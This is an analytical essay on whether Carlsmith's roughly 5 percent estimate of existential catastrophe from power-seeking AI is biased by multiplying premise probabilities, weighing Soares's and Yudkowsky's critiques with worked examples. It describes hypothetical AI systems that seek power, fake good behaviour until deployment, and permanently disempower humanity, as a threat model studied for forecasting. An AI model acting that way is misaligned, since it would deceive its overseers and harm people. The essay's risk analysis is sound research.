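# The multiple-stage fallacy charge against moderate estimates of AI risk

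## The 5 percent estimate and the accusation against it

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5 percent chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI, worked through a shortened version of the same argument with his own numbers that year and got 77 percent.

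Carlsmith and Soares believe different things about AI, which could explain a gap that large, but Soares also blamed Carlsmith's method. Carlsmith had split the question into premises, given each a probability and multiplied. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, feared that the resulting numbers were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". The name, more often "multiple-stage fallacy", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is the best known of the pessimists, the people who put the probability of AI catastrophe well above one half. He uses it to mean underestimating the probability of an event by listing stages the event must pass, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying.

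If the charge is right, the 5 percent is partly a by-product of how Carlsmith structured his argument, and he could have reached a much higher number without changing his mind about AI. If it is wrong, the pessimists have to make their case about AI itself, premise by premise.

### The six premises

The worry behind the estimate is older than Carlsmith's report. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls it the argument from power-seeking, which holds that artificial agents with many different goals will want power and that humanity will lose power as they gain it. An agent with almost any goal can better achieve it with money, computers, influence over people and nobody in a position to switch it off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with an industrial disaster. Fallout from a melted reactor may be very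 hard to contain, but a power-seeking AI system would also be working against the people trying to stop it.

Few AI systems could do this, so Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A chess program plans in a narrow sense, but winning at chess brings little power, and the program has no model of anything beyond the board.

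Carlsmith roughly follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction would count, and he thinks any permanent and unintended loss of human power very probably would too, even if humans were still alive.

The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith chose a date within many readers' lifetimes so that they could expect to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

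| | Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
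| 4 | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his first number on his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise 80 percent because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful, or even necessary, for much of what people will want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20 percent covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work instead.

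The third premise, together with the fifth, lowers the total most. It compares the difficulty of building APS systems that would cause no trouble in any situation they actually meet with that of building APS systems that would cause trouble in some of those situations but look good enough for somebody to deploy. Carlsmith expects developers to have trouble controlling what their systems aim at, especially with methods like today's machine learning, which select for good behaviour on some measure without letting developers directly set or understand the objectives. But he also thinks that fifty years is a long time to work on the problem, that ordinary testing would expose many faults, and that a system successfully faking good behaviour until its release is a fairly specific thing to expect. He therefore gives the premise a probability of 40 percent.

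He thinks serious harm becomes much more likely once those premises hold. He goes no higher than 65 percent partly because warning shots, harmful failures short of catastrophe, could prompt developers and governments to correct course. He has a similar hope about the fifth premise. He estimates that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control, and the world might correct course before then. He admits he has not thought very much about the sixth premise.

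He cautioned against relying heavily on the 5 percent estimate, which he called subjective and highly unstable, and he doubted that his premises were precise enough for a real forecasting contest. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent (in an earlier reply to comments on the draft, he had put the low end at 0.1 percent). His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10 percent. Even 40 percent is only about half of Soares's figure, so instability alone doesn't account for the difference between their estimates.

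Carlsmith also had two reasons for distrusting his own argument. The story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried, hazily by his own account, to allow for both in his numbers. Both are reasons to lower an estimate regardless of how many premises the argument has, so some of what looks like an effect of multiplying probabilities may be deliberate discounting.

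### Why the multiplication itself is sound

P(A) stands for the probability of a claim A. P(B | A), a conditional probability, is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. For three claims the chain rule of probability theory is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Multiplying that by P(C | A and B) gives P(A and B and C). The claims need not be independent, because the conditional probabilities account for any dependence between them. The claims can be taken in any order, and the rule works for any number of them.

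That is why the rule itself cannot be a fallacy. Suppose a critic splits Carlsmith's fifth premise into two steps: AI systems permanently disempower the people of one large country, and then, given that, they do the same to nearly everyone else. If 40 percent was right for the whole premise, and the premise can't come true without the first step, the two new probabilities must multiply to 40 percent, as 50 and 80 percent do. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent cannot lower the answer by adding steps, and a step that already follows from the earlier ones has a probability of 1 and changes nothing. Yudkowsky does not dispute this. His first complaint is that people leave out the conditional probabilities the rule requires.

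The result can still be wrong in two ways. The estimates of the conditional probabilities may be poor. Also, their product is the probability that all six premises are true, which is slightly lower than the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI because it leaves out catastrophes in which at least one premise fails.

### Three faults under one name

Yudkowsky first made the charge in a Facebook post, and versions of it later appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and on Arbital, a wiki. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes the core of the charge, a numbered list of complaints that comes down to three faults. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had named six stages and given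 Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, so Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance at that point.

One fault is failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose three stages all depend on a single unknown fact, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each stage has a 90 percent chance of happening if the fact is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. Each stage then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But anyone who learned that the first stage had happened would conclude that the fact is probably true, and should put the second stage at 82 percent and, if that happened too, the third at 89. The correct answer is therefore 36.5 percent, almost three times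 as high. Yudkowsky adds that forecasters who know to use conditional probabilities can still update too little, because people change their minds less when they imagine an early surprise than when they see it happen.

The error makes the total too low where early stages make later ones more likely, but it can also make the total too high. For example, a forecaster who forgot that a trillion-dollar disaster would make governments more cautious would give the next stage too high a probability.

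People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Their estimates tend toward the middle of the scale, and the resulting error grows with the number of stages. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for a stage will give any ten-stage event less than 11 percent, including those that in fact occur. The habit is hard to break because it seems sensible. According to Arbital, it is especially dangerous for people who know the research on overconfidence, because a series of 90 percent estimates looks reckless to them. Yudkowsky also points out that a sceptic who wants a low number can easily get one by adding stages.

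The remaining fault is ignoring other routes to the outcome. An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of a list of stages treats the outcome as conjunctive. If the outcome can also happen without one of the stages, the product leaves out those cases, even if the forecaster has judged every listed stage well.

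Guarding against one of these faults may not help with another. More extreme probabilities correct timidity but don't account for a route the forecaster missed. A forecaster can think of every route and still fail to imagine how much an early success would have taught her. So a critic who shows that an estimate has many stages and a low product must also say which fault the forecaster committed and roughly how much it lowered the estimate.

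Yudkowsky goes further, calling this style of reasoning a "doomed methodology" that he has never used and that others shouldn't use either. His second example was a post in which Kaufman estimated the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that later technology could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that his numbers were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he could see no serious alternative route to revival. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough.

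He also conceded that an early version of his model had so many categories of "other" that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which is much the sort of thing Yudkowsky was complaining about. And he agreed that it is really hard to imagine a world where the earlier stages have already succeeded. But he thought the method was good in general. Businesses use it all the time to estimate what share of customers will complete each step toward a purchase, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the total.

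The comparison with sales is of limited help to Carlsmith, because a shop can count how many visitors reached each step last month, but nobody can count worlds that contain APS systems. Every conditional probability in the report after the first premise therefore depends on imagining such worlds, and Yudkowsky expects people to update too little when they do that. Still, Kaufman is right that two examples, one of them disputed, can't establish that the method usually fails. The three known ways of doing the calculation badly are a reason to check for those mistakes, but giving up the calculation would need a further argument that direct guesses do better.

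### What Carlsmith had already granted

Carlsmith already knew of this criticism. Just before he gives his probabilities, he warns of three ways in which assigning them to the premises of a long argument might bias the result, and in a footnote he cites Yudkowsky on the multiple-stage fallacy along with Kaufman's reply. First, people may find it hard to imagine updating on the truth of the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Second, the result may depend too much on the number of premises, for instance because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities to any of them. Third, the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

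That matches Yudkowsky's list almost item for item. The only missing item is the motivated sceptic, a description that would fit Carlsmith poorly, since he calls the risk "disturbingly substantive" and thanks both Yudkowsky and Soares for their input on earlier stages of the work.

But he also argues that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen. Showing that one method of estimation has biases doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes really do require many conditions.

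Carlsmith also took the precaution of reworking the argument in an appendix. He used three premises instead of six, and also reversed the argument to estimate the probability of things going well. The versions agree, giving about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and about a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith already had the first answer and says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across all the versions. He had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and doubted that restating them did much to remove the bias. He also conceded that multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives a lower bound, and wrote that he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophic scenarios that don't fit the premises.

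Soares had read all this and found the report clear and well reasoned. He agreed that the risk is at least 5 percent and acknowledged that Carlsmith had raised the problem himself, but he was not satisfied with how Carlsmith had dealt with it. Both men accept that these biases are real. On method, they disagree about whether Carlsmith's precautions were enough to keep the biases out of his numbers.

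## Whether the premises were conditioned on one another

Carlsmith thought his three-premise version would only "possibly" help forecasters avoid underestimating how correlated the premises are. A forecaster who uses three premises instead of six still has to judge how much the truth of one should change the probability she assigns to the next.

Premises about AI can be correlated because something that isn't a premise affects several of them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the world handles AI badly, with careless companies and slow governments. If it does, each of three stages on the way to a catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 30 percent chance. Each stage therefore has a 60 percent chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 gets about 22 percent.

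The right answer is 0.378. All three stages happen with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if the world handles AI badly and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 if it doesn't, and 0.378 is the average of the two. The forecaster can reach the same number stage by stage if she revises her estimate of how likely the world is to handle AI badly after each stage.

| Stage | Chance that the world handles AI badly, given the earlier stages | Chance of the stage, given the earlier stages |
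|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |

The first stage is three times as likely in a world that handles AI badly, so seeing it happen raises her confidence that she lives in one from 50 to 75 percent. Seeing the second stage happen raises it to 90 percent. Her probabilities for the three stages, each conditional on the earlier ones, are therefore 0.6, 0.75 and 0.84, and their product is again 0.378.

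A forecaster who moves only halfway from 60 percent to the correct figure at each stage uses 60, 67.5 and 72 percent and gets 29 percent overall. The error grows with more stages. With six stages of this kind, using 60 percent for every stage gives under 5 percent, when the correct answer is almost 27 percent.

But ignoring the hidden cause lowers the answer substantially only if that cause strongly affects the stages. If each stage had a 65 percent chance in the badly run world and a 55 percent chance in the other, ignoring the connection would lower the answer only from about 22 percent to 21.6 percent. A critic who suspects this fault therefore needs to name a cause that strongly affects several premises and give some reason to think the forecaster overlooked it.

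A commenter on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* questioned whether Kaufman's cryonics estimate had conditioned later steps on earlier ones. Kaufman's figures implied roughly a 3 percent chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. The commenter argued that if it did go well, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful. Most of the later ways to fail, such as nobody ever developing the technology to extract the information, would then be less likely. The commenter doubted that Kaufman had allowed for every such possibility across some 30 events.

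### Soares's argument from correlation

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives two reasons why probabilities should rise steeply along a list of stages. One is that if one or two surprising stages have already happened, a common cause probably connects all the stages and will make the later ones more likely too. He thinks Silver missed this when estimating Trump's chances.

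His other reason is that the future usually surprises people. If it matches the first stages that somebody clearly named in advance, that person probably had some insight, and a forecaster should have fewer doubts about the remaining stages. Soares concludes that the later probabilities should become so high that splitting the claim into more steps could not lower the total any further. He suspected that he had not raised his own conditional probabilities enough, and that they would rise if he thought about them longer.

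A forecaster should learn more from a list's early successes the more they surprised her. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, if she gave an event probability *p*, seeing it happen can multiply her confidence in any hypothesis by at most 1/*p*. On Silver's numbers, Trump had about a 6 percent chance of passing the first four stages, so his success could justify becoming up to sixteen times as confident in some other view of him.

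Carlsmith gave his first two premises a joint probability of 52 percent. For somebody with his numbers, seeing both come true couldn't double the credibility of the pessimists' picture of AI. Seeing the first four come true, which he gave a 13.5 percent chance, could multiply it by more than seven. Soares's argument therefore has limited force against Carlsmith's number for premise 3, about the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), and much more force against his number for premise 5, about the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

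### Carlsmith's replies

Formally, Carlsmith conditioned each premise on the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires, and in places he describes how this affects the probabilities. He writes that if premises 2 and 3 are true, the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot", because people are then probably building systems that would seek power if deployed and that somebody will be tempted to deploy anyway.

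A footnote to Carlsmith's appendix is better evidence that he did condition his premises on one another. His three-premise version leaves out the premise about strong incentives, and there he lowers the alignment premise from 40 to 35 percent. He explains that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. If he had estimated the six premises separately and only called them conditional, he would have had no reason to change the 40 percent. Since he gave strong incentives an 80 percent chance, his estimate for the alignment premise without them would have to be about 15 percent (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35), though he doesn't state that figure.

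In his replies to Soares's comments, he answers more generally that an argument has a certain "true conjunctiveness", and that whoever states the argument should bring out that much and no more. He imagines a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This really does require several unlikely things, and you should estimate them more or less independently. He thinks many overly specific forecasts about technology are also conjunctive, though less obviously. So people need the judgement to divide an argument in places that make the correlations easy to see, and telling them to avoid long lists of stages isn't enough.

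When one factor underlies several premises, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should ask how likely that was, and also allow for the possibility that he wins without being one. Carlsmith points out that even the shark prediction involves some correlation. If you did win the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should start to suspect that the person who made the prediction has spooky foresight.

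This is good advice, and Carlsmith had not fully taken it. He agreed with Soares that if the early premises turn out to be true, that should reduce doubts about the later ones, and he named three factors that might connect them: a fast or concentrated take-off (AI abilities rising very quickly, or in very few hands), general civilizational incompetence, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". None of these is among his six premises. He may have considered them when setting his probabilities, but he says little about doing so. When he explains premise 5, for instance, he mentions slower take-offs as a source of hope without discussing whether the earlier premises make a slow take-off less likely. He told Soares that he hoped to work on versions of the argument built around such factors.

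He also doubted that all the factors are correlated. The absolute difficulty of alignment seemed to him pretty uncorrelated with when advanced AI arrives or how well civilisation responds to the problem. The best link he could find was that all three bear on whether Yudkowsky is right.

That seems correct about the problem in the abstract, but premise 3 is about how hard the job will be for the developers who face it. Carlsmith was hopeful partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and an early arrival would take away many of those years. Soares told him that he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, came after 2070. So the first and third premises are somewhat correlated, though Carlsmith had the 2070 deadline in mind when he chose his number for premise 3 and has probably allowed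 for part of the correlation.

In May 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Carlsmith thanks in the report, commented on Carlsmith's Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He agreed with the pessimists that multiplying stages can give too low a number, but he thought this applied less widely than they did. It happens, he wrote, when people are competently trying to achieve something and the main uncertainty is how hard and how effectively they are trying. Effort affects every step, so a forecaster does better to estimate the effort directly. But he thought the argument for AI catastrophe really was "brittle and conjunctive". People have to be able to build such a system by the relevant date, they have to decide to build it, and the system has to decide to disempower them even though they had an obvious incentive to avoid that.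 He left open that some different argument might explain several of these steps at once.

Christiano's account of the mechanism suggests that the strongest correlation in Carlsmith's list is between premises 4 and 5. Nobody in the first three premises is trying to bring about a catastrophe. In premises 4 and 5, AI systems are seeking power, first on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage and then on the scale of the whole world, much as Trump was trying to win at each of Silver's stages. Whatever made the systems capable and determined enough to cause the initial damage would also help them take power over the whole world.

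Carlsmith came close to conceding the point for premise 5. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising it to reflect "greater correlation" between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power. His own account of premise 4 gives a further reason to expect correlation. He expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so premise 4 can come true only if people have failed to respond to them adequately. People in such a world would already have shown some of the incompetence that would make premise 5 likely. On the other hand, a disaster on that scale would alarm governments far more than the earlier warnings had. Carlsmith had both considerations available and wrote that things would be "looking dire" by then, so he did revise his view of the world to some extent, but he may not have revised it enough if he put premise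 5 as low as 40 percent.

### How much the fault could have lowered the estimate

Even if Carlsmith ignored his own conditions completely, so that each of his six numbers is his probability for one premise taken alone, the chance that all six premises are true could be at most 40 percent. That is the smallest of the six numbers, and the premises can't all be true more often than the least likely one is. The chance would reach 40 percent only if the premises were as strongly correlated as possible, so that whenever one of the least likely premises came true, all the others did too. Neither Carlsmith nor Soares makes this calculation.

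If Carlsmith did condition his numbers to some extent, and raised them because he took the earlier premises as true, the limit is even lower. Part of the 40 percent he gave each of premises 3 and 5 would then come from that adjustment, so his starting probabilities would have been lower.

Even the 40 percent is generous to the critics. Premise 5 is about the power-seeking that premise 4 describes, so its unconditional probability is the probability that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone. If Carlsmith had thought that was 40 percent, he would hardly have given 5 percent as his estimate of the danger.

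A milder case gives a better idea of the likely size of the error. Suppose, as before, that there is an even chance that the world handles AI badly, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 all depend on it. Premises 3 and 5 each have a 70 percent chance if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, and premise 4 has chances of 90 and 40 percent. These average out to Carlsmith's own estimates of 40, 65 and 40 percent. Conditioning each premise on the earlier ones would give 40, 84 and 66 percent instead, and with the other three premises unchanged, the total would rise from about 5 percent to 11. These inputs are invented, but they assume a strong dependence, with two of the premises seven times as likely in the bad world as in the good one. They also assume that Carlsmith made no adjustment at all between the three premises, although he says he made a large one for premise 4.

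An estimate of 11 percent would leave most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent. The 40 percent limit would close just under half of it in percentage points. The limit would close more of the gap in ratio terms, since going from 5 to 40 percent is an eightfold increase and going from 40 to 77 is less than a doubling. But reaching 40 percent requires Carlsmith to have done no conditioning at all in a case where conditioning was all-important.

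Soares also disagrees with Carlsmith where there is little or nothing to condition on. He gives premise 1, which has no premise before it, a probability of 85 percent against Carlsmith's 65. In the three-premise version, he gives the alignment premise 95 percent against Carlsmith's 35, and the only condition is that people can build APS systems and afford to. Even if Carlsmith had ignored that condition entirely, correcting for it could raise his figure to at most 35 divided by 65, or about 54 percent, so the rest of the gap must come from different beliefs about AI.

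### Conditioning in notation and in imagination

The limit on the error doesn't show how well Carlsmith conditioned each premise on the earlier ones. A forecaster can write "given premises 1 to 3" beside a number and multiply accordingly without fully taking those premises into account. Taking them into account is much more work, because she has to picture a world where they have come true, think about what else would probably be true there, and judge how likely the next premise is in that world. According to Arbital, Silver "certainly knew about" conditional probabilities but probably still failed to adjust his estimates far enough.

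Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith. In a summary that Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, added to the exchange, Soares accepts that some arguments are conjunctive. But he thinks Carlsmith's way of breaking up the question will make survival look much too likely unless the forecaster is very good at pushing conditional probabilities toward the extremes. He sees no evidence of that skill in the report.

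Psychologists have some evidence that people adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine that something is true. If people reasoned as probability theory says they should, their probability for A when supposing B is true would equal their probability for A after learning that B is true. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared the two in three experiments and found substantial differences. Supposing B changed people's opinion of A less than learning B did. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion about imagined surprises. It gives less direct support to the claim that Carlsmith's numbers are too low, since the experiments tested ordinary judgement and he had spent a long report thinking about these scenarios. The difference also doesn't establish which probability was right, since people may overreact to real news.

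Some of the gap between Silver's implied 25 percent for Trump and the markets' 75 percent comes from what traders knew in March 2016 besides the fact that he had passed four stages, including which rivals had dropped out and how many delegates he had. Nobody has separated that part of the gap from the part Silver could have avoided with better imagination in August 2015, so this evidence is also inconclusive.

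One practised forecaster, commenting on Carlsmith's draft, worried more about the opposite mistake. In geopolitical forecasting, the commenter said, people tend to overestimate the chance that something happens. For example, they hear of a clash between two countries and raise the probability of war too far. The commenter, who had used chains of up to four steps, found that asking how likely each further step would be, given the one before, usually lowers people's estimates. This is one person's experience, on questions far easier to check than Carlsmith's, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who imagines a chain of events underestimates the later links.

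One way to test whether a forecaster has really conditioned the premises on one another is to ask about their common causes. Carlsmith could state how likely he thinks a fast take-off is, then suppose that the first four premises are true and state it again. If he believed that take-off speed mattered a lot to those premises and his answer hardly changed, he would be conditioning in notation only. He could also estimate all six premises separately for a fast and a slow take-off and combine the results. The shorter and reversed versions in his appendix don't replace these checks, because they divide the problem in the same way and leave out the common causes.

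Another check uses the last of his three candidates, that Yudkowsky is right. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith sketched an alternative argument with only two steps, the chance of AGI by 2070 and the chance that the people at MIRI are right about what would follow. He put no numbers on it, but his total limits what they could be. If he gave Soares's view a one in ten chance of being correct, and catastrophe is 77 percent likely on that view, this possibility alone would add almost 8 percentage points to his total. To keep the total near 5 percent, he must give Soares's view less than about one chance in fifteen, and even that leaves nothing for catastrophe on any other view. He may well have thought the pessimists that unlikely to be right. If he didn't, his conditional probabilities failed to account for a possibility he took seriously.

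The most direct test is to wait until the first two premises have come true and see whether Carlsmith's estimate for the rest changes. His original figures imply that the remaining four would then have about a 10 percent chance of all being true (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). If he instead put the chance at 30 percent, and no other bad news explained the rise, he would have good reason to think that his 2021 estimates for the later premises had not fully taken the first two as given. But there will be plenty of other news by then, about how well alignment methods work and how governments behave, and he would have to work out how much of the rise was due to that.

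## Whether the number of stages pulled the estimate down

A forecaster can take every earlier premise fully into account and still get too low a total if she is reluctant to give any premise a high probability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that if she puts each of *n* stages near 50 percent to seem reasonably uncertain, her total will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever event she is forecasting. That is 1 in 64 (1.6 percent) for the six stages in the main text of Carlsmith's report, and 1 in 8 (12.5 percent) for the three stages in one version in his appendix.

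Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between those two figures and "strikingly close to their geometric mean". The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product, is 4.4 percent. He offers this as a worry rather than a proof. Someone with no views about AI, who only wanted to avoid sounding sure of anything, could have reached much the same answer.

Silver's forecast for Trump fits the pattern exactly, since his 2 percent is simply 1 in 64, rounded.

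The next table shows how far a forecaster has to move from 50 percent to get a higher total if she gives every stage the same probability.

| Total | Each of six stages | Each of three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 37% |
| 50% | 89% | 79% |
| 77% | 96% | 92% |

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not must give each of the six stages a probability of almost 90 percent. Giving such high numbers can feel reckless even when they are right. Arbital notes that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which corresponded to something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. A forecaster who gave those two numbers without a market price to support them would have looked overconfident.

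In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland agrees that people avoid very high probabilities because such numbers seem overconfident, but argues that AI may warrant them. He thinks Carlsmith's way of dividing the question leads readers to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity, when they should also ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing one, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one did, which is higher than most people would guess from the 10 percent figure.

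### What the habit could have done to Carlsmith's numbers

Silver put all his stages at 50 percent or below, but Carlsmith's probabilities range from 40 to 95 percent. Carlsmith gave a high probability to the last premise and a fairly high one to the second, about incentives. His total is low mostly because he gave only 40 percent each to premises 3 and 5, on alignment and permanent disempowerment. Even if he had been certain of the other four, the total would have been only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4).

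Reluctance to assign high probabilities to the premises he already thought likely can have lowered his estimate by a factor of about three at most. A critic who thinks the estimate is too low by more than that has to argue that one or both of the 40% estimates should have been much higher. The same reluctance is a poor explanation for a 40%. It might lead a forecaster to say 70% instead of 90%, but it wouldn't lead him to call a claim probably false when he thinks it is probably true.

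A pull toward the middle raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones. Suppose caution led Carlsmith to report only the square root of the odds he would otherwise have given. Odds of 16 to 1 (94 percent) would then come out as 4 to 1 (80 percent), and squaring his reported odds would remove the caution. The table below squares his odds for each premise and also gives the quick answers Soares wrote down for the same six premises.

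| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, odds squared | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 78% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 31% | 90% |
| 4. Some seek power, with very large effects | 65% | 78% | 95% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 31% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |
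| Total | 5.1% | 5.3% | 69% |

Correcting for a fairly strong pull toward the middle leaves Carlsmith's total almost unchanged, because the two low probabilities fall about as much as the others rise. This correction is hypothetical, and a different kind of caution would give a different result. If he had set every probability 10 percentage points too low (5 for the last, which can't exceed 100), the corrected total would be about 13 percent. That would be a serious error, but it assumes that he underestimated every premise, including the two he thought more likely false than true.

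Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is close to 4.4 percent, the geometric mean of the figures that 50 percent per stage gives for six stages and for three. That mean is equivalent to putting 50 percent on each of four and a half stages, and Carlsmith never used an argument of that length. If his answers came from the habit Soares describes, the six-premise version should have given about 1.6 percent and the three-premise version about 12.5 percent. His six-premise answer was about 5 percent, more than three times its predicted figure, and his three-premise answer was a little under 5 percent, less than half its predicted figure.

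The interval from 1.6 to 12.5 percent is also wide enough to contain the estimate of almost anyone who considers the danger real but unlikely. Carlsmith's 5 percent would fall there whether the habit produced it or it reflected what he believed, so its falling there gives hardly any reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

### The three-premise version

A better test for the effect is to change the number of premises and see whether the estimate changes. If extra stages lower the estimate, merging them should raise it.

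In his shorter version, Carlsmith keeps the premise that APS systems become possible and affordable, at 65 percent. He drops the premise about incentives and gives the alignment premise 35 percent. He replaces the last three premises with one, that the deployed systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe, and gives it 20 percent. The product is about 4.6 percent, slightly below the 5.1 percent from six premises.

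The merged premise gives the clearest comparison. In the long version, Carlsmith's probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 25 percent. If he had arrived at 25 only because he was reluctant to give a high probability at each of the three steps, he should have given a larger number when he judged all three premises together, but he gave a smaller one. The geometric mean of his probabilities also fell, from 61 percent in the six-premise version to 36 percent in the three-premise version. If he had stayed near 61 percent per premise whatever the question, the shorter version would have given about 23 percent.

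The drop from 5.1 to 4.6 percent shouldn't count in Carlsmith's favour, though. Whenever all six premises are true, so are the three merged ones, so the shorter version cannot consistently get a lower probability than the longer one. The final premise needed about 23 percent to match 5.1 percent, but Carlsmith assigns only multiples of five. He chose 20, and 25 would have produced 5.7 percent. The two versions therefore agree to within rounding, and the comparison counts against the charge only because the total did not rise.

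Even that is weak evidence, because Carlsmith already had his six-premise answer and was aiming for consistency. A forecaster in that position can calculate the merged premise's probability from the earlier numbers. Any reluctance that had affected the six numbers would then carry over to the three. Carlsmith did find the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful", which suggests he was doing more than arithmetic.

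The shorter version still makes Carlsmith's position easier to judge. He gives humanity an 80 percent chance of reaching 2070 without a catastrophe of this kind, even if people can build APS systems and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to deploy. Someone who finds that absurd can object to it without relying on any argument about multiplying stages.

A cleaner test would give the long version to one group of forecasters and the short version to another, with neither seeing the other's numbers. Forecasters could also give a direct estimate before seeing the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* quotes a questionnaire that comes closer to this than Carlsmith's appendix does. It was meant for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and included a warning that they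 might shy away from suitably extreme probabilities. This was followed by a question about whether the product of their numbers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The comparison at least comes from people who didn't write the argument. But they have already multiplied their numbers when they answer, and the product may influence what they think they would have said.

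### Soares's two sets of numbers

Soares made the comparison with his own estimates. For the three-premise version, he had given 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He guessed that he would get a lower result with six premises, then chose the six numbers in the table above off the cuff, to the nearest 5 percent. They multiply to 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy in his own numbers.

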